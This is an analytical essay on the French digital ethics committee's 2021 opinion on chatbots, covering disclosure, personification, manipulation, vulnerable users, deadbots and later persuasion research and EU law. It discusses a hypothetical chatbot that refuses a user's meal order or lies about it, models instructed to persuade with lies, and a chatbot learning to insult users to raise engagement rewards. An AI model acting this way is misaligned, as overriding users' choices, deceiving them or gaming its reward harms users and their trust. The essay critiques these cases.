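# The French digital ethics committee's 2021 opinion on chatbots

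## What is the opinion, and how was it written?

*Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021) is the third opinion of France's National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics (CNPEN), an advisory body. It covers conversational agents, or chatbots, which the committee defined as machines that interact with users in spoken or written natural language. The members present adopted the text unanimously on 15 September 2021, and the committee published it on 9 November, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

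The opinion contains 13 recommendations, 10 design principles and 11 research questions. Most of them concern the human likeness of chatbots, disclosure (telling users they are talking to a machine), manipulation and vulnerable users. Two recommendations deal with "deadbots", chatbots that imitate the way a particular dead person spoke or wrote.

### The committee and its commission

The French Prime Minister chose the subject. In a letter of 15 July 2019, he asked the president of the National Consultative Ethics Committee for health and life sciences (CCNE) to start a pilot project on digital ethics covering three topics: chatbots, autonomous vehicles, and medical diagnosis with artificial intelligence. The CCNE, founded in 1983, had offered in 2018 to help set up a digital ethics body. The resulting committee, the CNPEN, held its first plenary meeting on 4 December 2019, on the CCNE's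 premises and under its authority.

The committee's founding press release, included in CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions* (2020), a collection of its early papers, partly explains why chatbots were on the list. They were already in telephones, online services and smart speakers. The release raises the issues of transparency about the data chatbots collect, the balance between respect for individuals and convenience, and the use of chatbots to influence people. By 2021 the emphasis had shifted. The opinion's main text is mostly about how talking with a machine affects people, and much of the discussion of data protection is in an annex on consent.

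The committee's 27 members included computer scientists, philosophers, doctors, lawyers and representatives of civil society. Its director was Claude Kirchner, an emeritus researcher at Inria, the national computer science institute. (The opinion names only 26 members. Christophe Lazaro, who is on the 2020 list, appears only as a contributor to the working group.) The committee's role was to give legislators and regulators "views, analyses and opinions", and to inform public debate. It could not make rules, so every "must" in the opinion is a request. The committee was temporary by design, but a permanent national committee now lists the opinion among its publications, as a lecture handout by Parlier and Lafont (2026) shows.

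Two members, Laurence Devillers and Alexei Grinbaum, led the work as co-rapporteurs. Devillers is a computer scientist who studies emotion in speech, and Grinbaum is a physicist and philosopher. The working group had five other members. The group could build on the work of CERNA, a French commission on research ethics in digital science, which had studied chatbots until 2019.

### Three interviews and a questionnaire

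The group held three interviews between February and May 2020, which is little expert testimony for an opinion that covers subjects as varied as toys and mourning. It heard Pierre Philip, a professor of medicine at Bordeaux who works on sleep, addiction and neuropsychiatry; Julia Velkovska, a sociologist at the telecoms company Orange and the research school EHESS; and a team from Easyrecrue, a recruitment technology firm.

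The larger exercise was CNPEN's public call for contributions, *Les enjeux éthiques des agents conversationnels*, which had questions on twenty themes. Thirteen concerned the use of chatbots and seven their design. Each theme had a short explanation, usually an example, and a few questions with space for free comment. In one example, a user wants to order a pizza and the chatbot suggests only one pizzeria, which may have a commercial agreement with the chatbot's designer, although fifteen in the neighbourhood would deliver. The committee asked whether the chatbot should list the others. It also asked whether insulting a chatbot is morally wrong, and whether a chatbot's lie is more or less acceptable than a person's.

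The opinion gives two sets of dates for this consultation. According to Annex 2, the call opened in July 2020 and contributions came in until January 2021, while Annex 4 has the consultation running from June to October 2020. ISPR Presence News' *Call* (2020) supports a July start, since it circulated the English version on 21 July, with a deadline of 30 September. In its 2020 collection, the committee gave the closing date as 31 October. The committee probably extended the deadline and then accepted late answers.

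The committee received 96 contributions from individuals and groups. Many came from university staff and students, including a good number in law and computer science. Others came from chatbot developers, telecoms specialists, bankers, consultants, and people working in health, justice or digital regulation. The committee wrote that the answers could not be considered representative, and it chose not to analyse them quantitatively. Instead, it used them in three working sessions meant to stimulate the group's own thinking.

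Some respondents thought that people need to treat a chatbot as something like a person to interact with it at all, while others wanted to avoid this as far as possible, even by banning chatbots from using "I". Developers thought it inevitable that a chatbot would be unable to give accurate information in some situations, while users tended to see mistakes as design failures. Respondents agreed more widely on transparency and respect for the user's autonomy. CNPEN published no counts, so a reader cannot tell how evenly respondents were divided.

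Teachers also used the questionnaire for their classes, and some companies used it for internal discussions of chatbot ethics, though the committee had planned neither use.

### Chatbots in 2021

Most chatbots of the time followed strategies that their developers had fixed in advance. The committee described them as chains of modules. In a voice assistant, one module turns speech into text and another analyses its meaning. Further modules track the conversation and choose a strategy for the reply, consulting a database or the web if necessary. The last ones compose the answer and speak it aloud. Some modules relied on machine learning, but more often they ran on rules written by programmers, and the committee said users got the impression of a "conversational agent without imagination".

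Large language models were beginning to change this. They are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. The committee singled out OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), and Google's LaMDA, which was trained on conversations so that it could talk freely about almost anything. It called the performance of such models "a real turning point" for chatbots. It also noted that GPT-3 could not reliably filter out racist, sexist and hateful text, and that nobody yet had experimental data on the effects of chatbots built this way.

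At least in its English version, the opinion inaccurately describes transformers, the type of network behind these models, as learning "without regard for the word order". A transformer processes the words of a passage in parallel, but it also receives information about their positions. Without that information, it could hardly produce grammatical French or English.

The opinion therefore covers two kinds of chatbot, and not all of its requests suit both. Some assume that the manufacturer can decide the chatbot's replies beforehand, while others make sense only for systems that produce sentences nobody has written. The committee expected to revisit the subject within three to five years, but it did so in less than two, presenting its *Systèmes d’intelligence artificielle générative* (2023) as a continuation of this opinion.

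Part of the background dates from 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, the first chatbot. It played a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who helps patients find their own solutions without steering them. The role suited a simple program, because ELIZA could keep a conversation going by turning the user's own words into questions. If a sentence contained the word "computer", it might ask whether the user was talking about it in particular. The "ELIZA effect" is now the name for the tendency to equate, without noticing, a dialogue with a computer and a dialogue with a human being. The committee considered this tendency central. It held that people project human traits onto anything that speaks to them, and that knowing it is a machine does not entirely stop them.

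(The English translation needs some care here. Its version of the questionnaire puts ELIZA's therapist "in Rome", where the French has only *psychothérapeute rogérien*, and a fragment of untranslated French survives a few lines further on.)

### Who has to do what

In the press release for the opinion, CNPEN's *Agents conversationnels* (2021), the committee addressed the ten design principles to industry and the thirteen recommendations to public authorities. The eleven research questions were topics for future work. The wording of the recommendations does not fit this division. Sorted by who is supposed to act, they look like this:

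| Who has to act | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers or developers | 1 (limit personification), 4 (insults), 5 (inform about deliberate manipulation), 6 (avoid malicious manipulation), 8 (vulnerable people), 10 (responsibility at work), 12 (technical rules for deadbots) |
| Public authorities or the legislator | 7 (toys), 11 (debate and law on deadbots), 13 ("guardian angel" chatbots) |
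| Both | 9 (chatbots that use physiological data) |
| Nobody named | 2 (disclosure), 3 (default name, pronouns and voice) |

Seven of the thirteen recommendations apply to companies alone. The opinion itself is organized differently, with recommendations for the uses of chatbots and principles for their design, and the committee wrote that the text was primarily for researchers in computer science. The committee raised the possibility of regulation in several places, but for most of the recommendations it did not specify a law, a supervisor or a penalty. It may have expected the state to make manufacturers comply, which could explain why a text meant mainly for researchers makes so many recommendations to companies.

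Design principle 5 calls for new ethical and legal rules on conversation data, which a company cannot make by itself.

### Ethics by design

The committee's general method for developers is "ethics by design", which means that the people who build a technical system should consider fundamental values while designing it. It comes from older approaches such as value-sensitive design, which have been in development for more than three decades. The committee added that nobody can simply translate values into computer code, and that programmers, businesses, users and policy makers all have to take part.

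Design principle 1 turns the idea into a procedure. During the design phase, developers examine every technical choice that could cause an ethical tension, meaning a conflict between values or a threat to one of them. If they find a possible problem, they look for a technical solution that would reduce or remove it, then test that solution in realistic conditions of use.

The testing gives the principle some force, since a fix that works only in the laboratory would fail. But the first step depends on developers noticing the problem, and the committee wrote that they are often unaware of the tensions their chatbots will cause. This is harder with learning systems, because neither the user's words nor the chatbot's strategy is easy to predict. The principle also gives no guidance on whether to release a product when the developer has tried and failed to find a technical solution. The committee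 seems to have regarded the method as unfinished, since it asked public authorities to fund research on versions suited to chatbots.

Bias is the committee's main example of how to evaluate a system against a value. Someone has to measure whether a chatbot discriminates, because a company's claim that it does not is insufficient. A speech system trained only on adult voices might have to serve children. A recruitment chatbot that keeps learning might treat early candidates differently from later ones because its settings have changed in between. Under design principle 2, developers are to work on bias in the algorithm, the parameters it optimises, and the training and validation data. The committee conceded that developers can correct a bias only if they know about it. It also asked whether tests should measure equality of opportunity or equality of outcomes, but left the question open.

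Under design principle 9, developers should adapt chatbots to local cultural codes, because emotional small talk is a normal way to begin a friendly relationship in some societies and a sign of insincerity in others. This could conflict with the principle on bias, for instance where a local code treats men and women differently. The committee had no general rule for such conflicts between values and wanted people to settle them case by case.

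Under design principle 7, developers should help users understand a chatbot's behaviour. The committee was concerned about replies that make no sense in context, such as a remark about the weather in answer to "How are you?", which can upset users or end the conversation. It wanted users to be able to recognise a coherent "reasoning" behind the answers, although it insisted that the machine does not think. But an explanation can be coherent without describing the calculation that produced the answer, and a chatbot that appears to give its reasons may well seem more human.

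### Records, insults and work

Holding anyone accountable for what a chatbot does requires evidence, which is largely the conversation itself. In design principle 4, the committee therefore wanted chatbots to be able to save parts of their conversations for legal proof or security, and wanted their architecture, data and dialogue strategies to be open to audit. It acknowledged the conflict with protecting personal data but did not settle how much to keep, and suggested that regulation might have to. In principle 5, it used the existing rules for health data as a model. The comparison is reasonable, since a voice can reveal a speaker's age, origin, health and emotions regardless of the words spoken.

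The respondents also disagreed about insults. Some saw nothing wrong with abusing a program that understands no more than a refrigerator does. Others thought that doing so degrades the person, or that the habit might carry over to how they treat people. The committee leaned towards the second group, reasoning that nobody can entirely strip language of its human associations. In recommendation 4, it advises manufacturers to plan for insults and to ensure that the chatbot neither insults the user back nor reports the user to an authority. It also advises them to keep insults out of the training material if the chatbot learns from data.

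The ban on answering insults in kind matters because developers often measure success by engagement, the user's willingness to go on talking, and a system could learn to insult people if they respond to it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had picked up racist remarks from internet users in 2016. The committee also wanted research on detecting insults automatically. A detector normally needs examples of insults, so manufacturers would have to use the material they remove from one system to build another.

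At work, chatbots can assign tasks, follow the progress of projects, train staff and help with recruitment. The committee held that human beings are always responsible for what any chatbot says, because a machine is not a moral agent. It divided that responsibility among the user, the developer, the "trainer" who selects the data and optimises the learning algorithm, and the manufacturer who puts the product on the market, in shares that depend on the case. Recommendation 10 is meant to make this division workable in a company. Under it, the manufacturer should provide for control and audit mechanisms, so that people can trace a malfunction to whoever is responsible, and should study side effects. The committee's worries for employees included isolation, emotional load and loss of autonomy, though it admitted that no systematic studies had yet tested them.

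Recommendation 13 concerns the "guardian angel", a chatbot that would protect its user's personal data. The committee asked public authorities for a framework to limit paternalism, presumably because such a chatbot could also start controlling what its user may share. The committee named no existing product and gave the idea only a few lines.

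## How human may a chatbot seem, and when does it manipulate?

CNPEN's central argument starts from the fact that people project human traits, such as thought, will, desire, consciousness and even gender, onto whatever speaks. The committee considered this projection spontaneous and unavoidable. The illusion usually passes quickly, but sometimes it persists.

The next argument concerns responsibility. If a chatbot introduces itself as "your doctor", the user may credit it with a doctor's competence and responsibility for the advice. A machine cannot bear that responsibility, because it does not understand what it says and nobody can hold it to account. If users hold the chatbot responsible, the people who designed and sold it may escape attention. The committee described the danger more dramatically, as the rise of "novel uncontrollable agents" that would not obey existing norms. It concluded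 that users should never perceive a chatbot as a responsible person.

Manufacturers cannot stop users from projecting human traits onto a chatbot, but they choose the voice, manner of speaking and character that strengthen this projection. Under recommendation 1, they must therefore limit how much they personify their chatbots and tell users about the biases that come from treating a machine as human.

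The committee gave no evidence that seeing human traits in a chatbot leads people to hold it responsible. People can find a chatbot charming, or feel sorry for it, and still complain to the company when it gets a booking wrong. And if users project human traits onto chatbots spontaneously, no manufacturer can guarantee that they will "never" see a chatbot as a responsible person. The recommendation is more reasonable as a request that manufacturers stop encouraging the confusion, but it still doesn't say how much personification is too much. The committee left that to be decided for each application.

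The committee also wrote that nobody should consider a machine a person, but some philosophers leave that question partly open. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. If so, discouraging users from seeing a mind in a chatbot could one day mislead them. The objection is weaker against the argument about responsibility. Infants and animals deserve protection, but nobody holds them responsible for what they do. A chatbot could likewise matter morally and still be unable to answer for its advice. The committee did not discuss the harder case of a system that could act for moral reasons.

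### Names, voices and the word "I"

The committee rejected both allowing human-like design without limits and trying to eliminate it at all costs, because the illusion that a chatbot is human can help or harm. A "virtual nurse" relies on patients projecting human traits onto it to get them to follow a medical protocol. A chatbot that gives the public legal information, by contrast, should sound different enough from a person that nobody mistakes it for one.

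A company may name its chatbot to bring customers closer to the brand, while a public institution may leave its chatbot nameless to stress its impartiality. Users also name chatbots themselves, as children name toys, and the committee thought it would not be feasible to forbid this. But a name makes the machine seem like an individual. The committee cited the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who held that individuation gives technical objects a dignity that makes destroying them morally problematic. By that reasoning, erasing a chatbot's memory would be morally questionable. The committee did not endorse this conclusion, but it saw the example as a sign that naming can cause ethical tensions.

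Names, pronouns and voices can also carry gender bias, for instance if every assistant that takes orders sounds like a woman. In Recommendation 3, the committee asks for equitable default settings in chatbots for public use "whenever possible", and for users to be able to change the defaults of a personalised chatbot at home. This does not quite match what it wrote shortly before, that users' creative freedom needs limits, especially when they give a chatbot a gendered name. The recommendation contains no such limit, so users can bring back the stereotype that the manufacturer avoided.

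The committee did not recommend banning chatbots from saying "I", as some respondents wanted. It found the pronoun "conceptually troubling" because its referent is unclear, but considered a general ban equally problematic. "I am here to help you" is a quick way to explain what a chatbot is for. The committee did say that the pronoun must not assign competences or responsibilities to the machine. However, it listed "I am your doctor", which should fail that rule, among its examples of useful first-person speech.

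### Telling users that it is a machine

Recommendation 2 requires that anyone talking with a chatbot be told clearly that it is a machine, in a form and at a time that depend on the case. Under design principle 3, users should also be told the chatbot's purpose at a suitable point, perhaps at the start or end of the conversation. The end seems a poor time if the purpose is to sell something. Design principle 6 adds that users should be told about the data the chatbot collects, its ability to adapt, and any profiling, which means predicting a user's psychological, economic or other traits.

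The committee thinks that disclosure helps users realise sooner that they are talking to a machine, but that some become emotionally involved anyway, seriously or for entertainment. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure persuasion rather than attachment, so they test the related claim that people who know they are talking to a machine can still be influenced by it.

The evidence supports the committee on this point, and some of it goes further. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI chatbot and others that they were talking to a fellow participant. In both groups, a large language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial position. People who believed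 they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They apparently saw little point in arguing, since participants in pilot studies had rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many thought its position was fixed in advance. Disclosure thus made the chatbot more influential, at least on a low-stakes question.

Labelling written messages as AI-generated does not seem to help much either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites research in which such labels did not make the messages less persuasive. Teaching people about AI may help more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) supports the less noticed half of recommendation 1, which asks manufacturers to explain biases to users.

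Telling users what a chatbot is trying to do is a stronger measure than telling them it is a chatbot. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this stronger measure with 1,290 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, talked with a model of the GPT-4 family that argued against it, and rated the belief again. The researchers told 132 of them beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, while 333 had the standard conversation without the warning. The warning did not detectably weaken the conversation's effect on belief, though the researchers had planned their sample to detect a halving of the effect and could have missed a smaller loss. The effect shrank substantially when they instructed the model to persuade without facts or arguments.

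### The fast-food order

The committee distinguished direct manipulation, through false or skewed information, from indirect manipulation through "nudges". A nudge inconspicuously pushes someone towards one choice while leaving the other options open. For example, a chatbot might encourage its user to exercise by mentioning athletic friends.

The opinion's main test case is a chatbot that refuses to order a fast-food meal because the user has not exercised enough. The committee left open whether the chatbot should lie and say that the restaurant has run out of supplies, or explain its refusal in detail, including the medical advice against the meal.

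The explanation is better than the lie because it lets the user object that the medical advice does not apply, or that today is a birthday. But neither is really a nudge, since refusing the order removes an option. A nudging chatbot would give its reasons and then place the order if the user still wanted the meal.

Simon (2026) makes a similar distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses this process by deceiving them. By this definition, the explanation is persuasion and the lie is manipulation. The remark about athletic friends is harder to classify, because it may be true and still work mainly through embarrassment. The committee's term "manipulation" covers all three, which makes it less useful for deciding what to forbid.

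The committee's assessment also depended on whether the nudge serves the developer's goal, the user's or the community's. Even a well-meant nudge can be wrong for a particular person, because developers work out what is good for people on average. Exercise and a balanced diet suit most people, but a reminder to eat less could harm a user with an eating disorder. The committee left it to the developer to balance what is good on average against what is good for the individual. It thought that broad agreement among users about the purpose would make manipulation less objectionable, but such agreement does not protect a user for whom the nudge is wrong.

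The committee also said that manipulation is morally problematic however useful it is, and called for strict limits regardless of context. This is hard to reconcile with its advice to judge each case by its purpose. Perhaps it meant that a good purpose can excuse some influence but not all, though it did not say what the limits are.

Under Recommendation 5, if a chatbot's intended use includes influencing behaviour, the manufacturer must tell users and obtain their consent, which they can withdraw at any time. The right to withdraw settles much of the fast-food case. A user who asked for a strict diet coach on Monday can tell it on Friday to stop and order the meal. The lie would defeat this right, because a user who believes that the kitchen is out of supplies has no reason to withdraw consent. Consent therefore has to cover each way the chatbot influences the user, and a general notice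 on the first day would not be enough. The recommendation also requires that users be told the nature and origin of the chatbot's messages and asked to be careful before sharing them.

Under Recommendation 6, manufacturers must seek technical ways to prevent malicious manipulation and threats, and users must be able to flag unwanted expressions so that the developer can modify the chatbot. Prevention is easier when programmers have written the replies in advance than when a language model composes them. Flagging depends on users noticing the manipulation. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of talking avatars, cites research in which people detected few manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less after a well-timed warning. Such a warning may therefore protect users better than letting them flag manipulation.

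### Lies and rewards

The committee did not think every lie was wrong. People lie out of modesty or generosity, or leave out details to spare someone. It asked whether a chatbot should refuse to answer "Do I have cancer?" and refer the user to a human, but gave no answer. One of its more worrying examples was Lil Miquela, an animated character with over three million Instagram followers, who spoke about "sexual abuse" she had supposedly suffered.

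A chatbot that makes a false statement has no malicious intent, because it does not understand its sentences and can rarely check whether they are true. The committee therefore directed moral judgement at the manufacturer, based on the precautions it took against manipulation or its failure to anticipate the problem when developing the system or selecting the data. French law supports this approach, since a chatbot is not a legal person. The committee found the existing rules quite limited because they mostly concern contracts, where they require good faith and the disclosure of decisive information, and void consent obtained by fraud. Consumer law also prohibits deceptive commercial practices.

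Later evidence makes the test of precautions more demanding. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They instructed language models to argue for or against the theory, with permission to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative. But a simple instruction to provide only accurate information dramatically reduced that model's ability to persuade, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. Under the committee's test, a manufacturer who left out such a simple instruction would have little excuse.

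Manipulation can also arise without anyone planning it. In reinforcement learning, a chatbot tries different replies, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the strategy with the highest total reward over time. Developers often reward engagement, measured by the length of the exchange or by signs of interest such as laughter, smiles and nods. A chatbot could therefore learn to insult people if insulted users tend to reply, because each insult would prolong the conversation and raise the reward.

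Recommendation 5 does not cover this case, because it applies only to influence that is part of the chatbot's intended use. Recommendation 6 also fits badly, because nobody acted with malice. Recommendation 4 forbids chatbots from answering insults with insults, but the underlying fault is the choice of reward, and none of the thirteen recommendations deals with what manufacturers should reward instead.

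### Does an open nudge still work?

A nudge is inconspicuous by definition, so the disclosure in recommendation 5 might stop it from working. If influence worked only in secret, requiring disclosure would amount to a ban. The English version of the opinion adds to the confusion by objecting to deception "if it is not clearly presented" to users, since users who are clearly told about a deception are no longer deceived.

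*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared covert and open persuasion in a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a policy question with two possible answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

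Openness clearly does not prevent persuasion. But the experiment does not prove that secrecy weakens it, because the amount of argument also differed: the covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up, while the open conversation was designed to persuade. Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, since chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) argues more broadly that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. In one of those studies, with nearly 20,000 conversations, AI systems moved people's views about 5 points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did.

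The effects of an open conversation can last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. With GPT-4o, conversations were also 41% more persuasive than a fixed message, and with GPT-4.5 they were 52% more persuasive. This supports the committee's concern with dialogue in particular. But Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a single message tailored to the participant's belief could replace the whole dialogue, so the advantage of conversation may lie partly in fitting the argument to the person.

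These experiments concern arguments, and an argument can still persuade after disclosure because its reasons are as good or bad whoever gives them. A remark about athletic friends gives users less to think about, so a warning might well make it ineffective. The research on well-timed warnings cited in *Whale You Go Green?* gives this some support. If so, recommendation 5 would hinder honest persuaders little and would mainly weaken techniques that depend on users not noticing them, which is presumably what the committee wanted.

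Asking for consent would also let users refuse, as some would. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the United States and Britain judged persuasive political outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom than outreach without a persuasive aim. Persuasive outreach also made British participants less willing to take part, while the decline among Americans was not statistically significant.

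### The law in December 2026

When the committee wrote its opinion, France had no law requiring chatbots to disclose that they were machines. The committee's model was a California law, Senate Bill 1001, in force since 1 July 2019. The opinion's box on the subject begins by overstating the law's scope, applying the duty to the developers of "all conversational agents", but Annex 2 gives the scope correctly. The law prohibits people from using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote, and those who disclose the bot are not liable. It applies to whoever uses the bot, although the committee wrote of developers.

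Recommendation 2 is much broader than California's law. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses a discontinued field experiment in which undisclosed AI accounts tried to persuade people on Reddit. Accounts that neither sell anything nor campaign for votes would probably fall outside California's law, but Recommendation 2 would cover them.

The European Union came closer to the committee's position with its AI Act, which was a draft in 2021 and became law in 2024. Article 50 (Article 52 in the draft) requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. People must be told no later than the first interaction, which is stricter than the flexible timing in recommendation 2. Like the draft, the Act exempts some systems that the law authorises for detecting or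 prosecuting crimes.

According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems. It did not postpone the duty to disclose chatbots, and the law firm COBALT confirms that the transparency obligations of Article 50 apply from 2 August 2026. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes that fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

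Article 5, which prohibits certain uses of AI, has applied since 2 February 2025. The draft the committee described banned subliminal techniques that cause physical or psychological harm. The final text also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, whether they aim to distort people's behaviour or only have that effect. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban protects people made vulnerable by their age, disability or social or economic situation. The amendment added two prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026, but they concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026).

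The lie about the fast-food order would probably be legal under Article 5 of the AI Act. It is deceptive and changes the user's decision, but missing a hamburger is too minor to count as significant harm. The committee's Recommendation 5 would still require the user's consent, while the AI Act has no general consent requirement for everyday nudges. The Act also does not regulate a chatbot's name, voice or use of "I".

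## What protection did the committee want for vulnerable users and the dead?

In a footnote, CNPEN defined vulnerable people as minors or adults who are vulnerable because of their age or a physical or mental disability, disorder or condition, such as autism, Alzheimer's disease, anxiety or depression. The main text adds people "in a position of vulnerability" without defining the phrase. It could cover someone who has just lost a husband or a job, though the footnote mentions neither grief nor loneliness.

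The committee also thought that a chatbot could make a healthy person vulnerable. Its example was Azuma Hikari, a holographic "virtual girlfriend" sold by the Japanese company Gatebox, which can turn the lights on and off, send text messages and hold a conversation. The committee feared that users could become emotionally dependent on it. But the recommendations give such users little protection. Only recommendation 9 mentions dependency, and it covers only chatbots that read body data. The committee asked for research on the long-term effects of virtual companions.

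### Children, patients and body data

Children already talk to their toys, and they become more attached to a toy that answers. The committee thought that a chatbot toy could also influence what a child says and feels. Under recommendation 7, public authorities must assess these effects, particularly in toys for young children, and regulate such chatbots to take account of children's linguistic, emotional and cultural development. This goes further than the draft AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable groups, which applied only to cases involving harm. However, the recommendation leaves open whether companies may sell the toys before anyone has assessed them.

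The committee's examples from education suggest what it meant by linguistic development. A chatbot might teach pupils sentences that are too literary for the occasion, or a pronunciation that no person has, because it is averaged from many voices. The worry about literary sentences applies more to the chatbots of 2021 than to current ones, which can change their style on request. The committee also saw an advantage for autistic children and people in rehabilitation, since a machine can repeat an instruction many times without losing patience. That advantage is uncertain if the chatbot learns from recordings of human teachers, because it may reproduce their impatience.

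Some patients trust a chatbot more easily than a doctor because they see it as neutral and it doesn't make them feel guilty. Psychiatrists usually spend the first few interviews gaining such trust, and a doctor can later use what the patient has told the machine. Under Recommendation 8, manufacturers must seek to respect the dignity and autonomy of vulnerable users, and must design medical chatbots so that patients neither trust them excessively nor confuse them with a qualified physician. The confusion is much easier to prevent, since a clear label removes it. But a label may do little about excessive trust, since some patients confide in the machine because it is not a doctor.

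Recommendation 9 deals with chatbots connected to devices such as smartwatches, which measure heart rate, temperature, blood oxygen or the skin's electrical response. These chatbots can encourage healthy habits, but one that interprets every change in a user's heartbeat can also cause anxiety. The committee expected a greater effect on more vulnerable people. Designers must study the risk of dependency, and public authorities must supervise the effect on personal autonomy. Supervision is important because a company that measures its success by how long people keep using the product has little reason to look hard for dependency.

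### Simulated emotion

Affective computing is the use of machines to detect, model or simulate human emotions. Rosalind Picard of MIT laid the foundations of the field in a 1995 article. A chatbot might estimate from a user's words or voice that the user is sad, choose a strategy for sad users, and answer in a sympathetic tone. The estimate is only a probability, calculated from data on many other people's emotions. CNPEN warned that users could still become attached to such a chatbot, feel guilty towards it or trust it without good reason.

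Under design principle 8, developers should use affective computing only as far as the chatbot's purpose requires, and should consider emotion detection and artificial empathy with particular care. Detecting sadness would be hard to justify in a chatbot that sells train tickets, but might be justified in one that supports psychiatric patients. Under design principle 10, developers should also explain the limits of these systems so that users do not overestimate the simulated emotion.

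The committee's own example of a "sad" chatbot shows how little the test can settle. Such a chatbot could worsen one person's depression and relieve another's pain. Its purpose and technique are the same for both users, so the developer would have to know which user is which. Recommendation 8 raises the same difficulty, because a general-purpose chatbot can adapt to a depressed user only if it first looks for signs of depression, presumably in everyone. Principle 8 is meant to restrain this kind of emotion detection. The committee did not discuss the conflict, but a developer could reasonably argue that looking for signs of a crisis is proportionate.

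Later evidence gives some support to the worry about dependence. *Our Data After Us*, an October 2025 study by the French data protection authority (CNIL), cites research by MIT and OpenAI in which 10% of ChatGPT users felt lonelier or had less contact with other people. But the percentage alone does not show that ChatGPT was the cause, since people may become lonely for other reasons and then turn to a chatbot.

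Individual cases have influenced French politicians more directly. An amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, would ban social networks from offering AI chatbots to minors. It cites the suicides of two young Americans, Sewell Setzer, who was 14, and Zane Shamblin, who was 23 and spent his last moments talking with ChatGPT. Their deaths do not establish how much the chatbots contributed, but they show the limits of protecting people by category. The ban would not have covered Shamblin because he was an adult. Under the committee's definition, he would count as vulnerable only if he had a condition such as depression, and the manufacturer would have had to recognise it from the conversation.

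### Words the dead never said

Deadbots are chatbots that developers train on a dead person's conversations. The committee saw them as the latest in a long series of ways to remember the dead, from writing to photographs and recordings, but thought they needed special attention because they generate sentences the person never said. Such a sentence can be attributed to the dead person only as something they could have said, but it still has a real effect on the listener.

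The committee's main example was a young Canadian man who used GPT-3 to imitate conversations with his dead girlfriend. The opinion quotes him as saying that the chatbot "seemed to perceive emotions" and said the right sentence at the right time. OpenAI then restricted access for the Californian computer scientist whose work had made the imitation possible. This was a private supplier's decision, and another supplier could have decided differently.

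The contrasting example came from Japan in 2018. Relatives could use a humanoid robot with a 3D-printed mask of the dead person's face, which reproduced the person's recorded speech and gestures. It said nothing that the person had not said while alive, and it worked for only 49 days, the traditional period of mourning. The committee called it a deadbot, although it lacked the feature that was supposed to set deadbots apart. (The committee also attributed the robot to a company, but its footnote links to the website of the STARTS Prize, an award for art and technology, so the robot may have been closer to an artwork than a product.)

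Words invented for a dead person can have consequences well beyond the family. CNIL describes a 2025 homicide trial in the United States in which the victim's sister used recordings, photographs and AI to make a video of her dead brother forgiving the defendant. She was convinced he would have done so. The judge said he loved the video and had heard the forgiveness, but the forgiveness was the sister's guess. Every reply from a deadbot is a similar guess, with no relative to check it. A deadbot may also repeat opinions the person gave up years before death, because its training data can come from any part of the person's life.

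### Consent and dignity

The committee wanted consent rules to distinguish between consent given before and after death, and between the person's own consent and that of the heirs. The simplest case is a person who agrees while alive, as customers of the American company HereAfter AI do. They spend hours answering an automated interviewer, and their relatives can later talk with the resulting chatbot. If the person was not asked before dying, only the heirs can agree, which the committee found problematic because personal data are not transferable under current law.

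Recommendation 5 lets living users withdraw their consent to influence at any time, but a woman who approved her deadbot while alive cannot withdraw her consent after she dies, even if the deadbot says something cruel to her son. The committee concluded that, without a specific law, the decision to use a deadbot lies entirely with the user. An expiry date would partly make up for the dead person's inability to withdraw consent, since the deadbot would eventually stop anyway.

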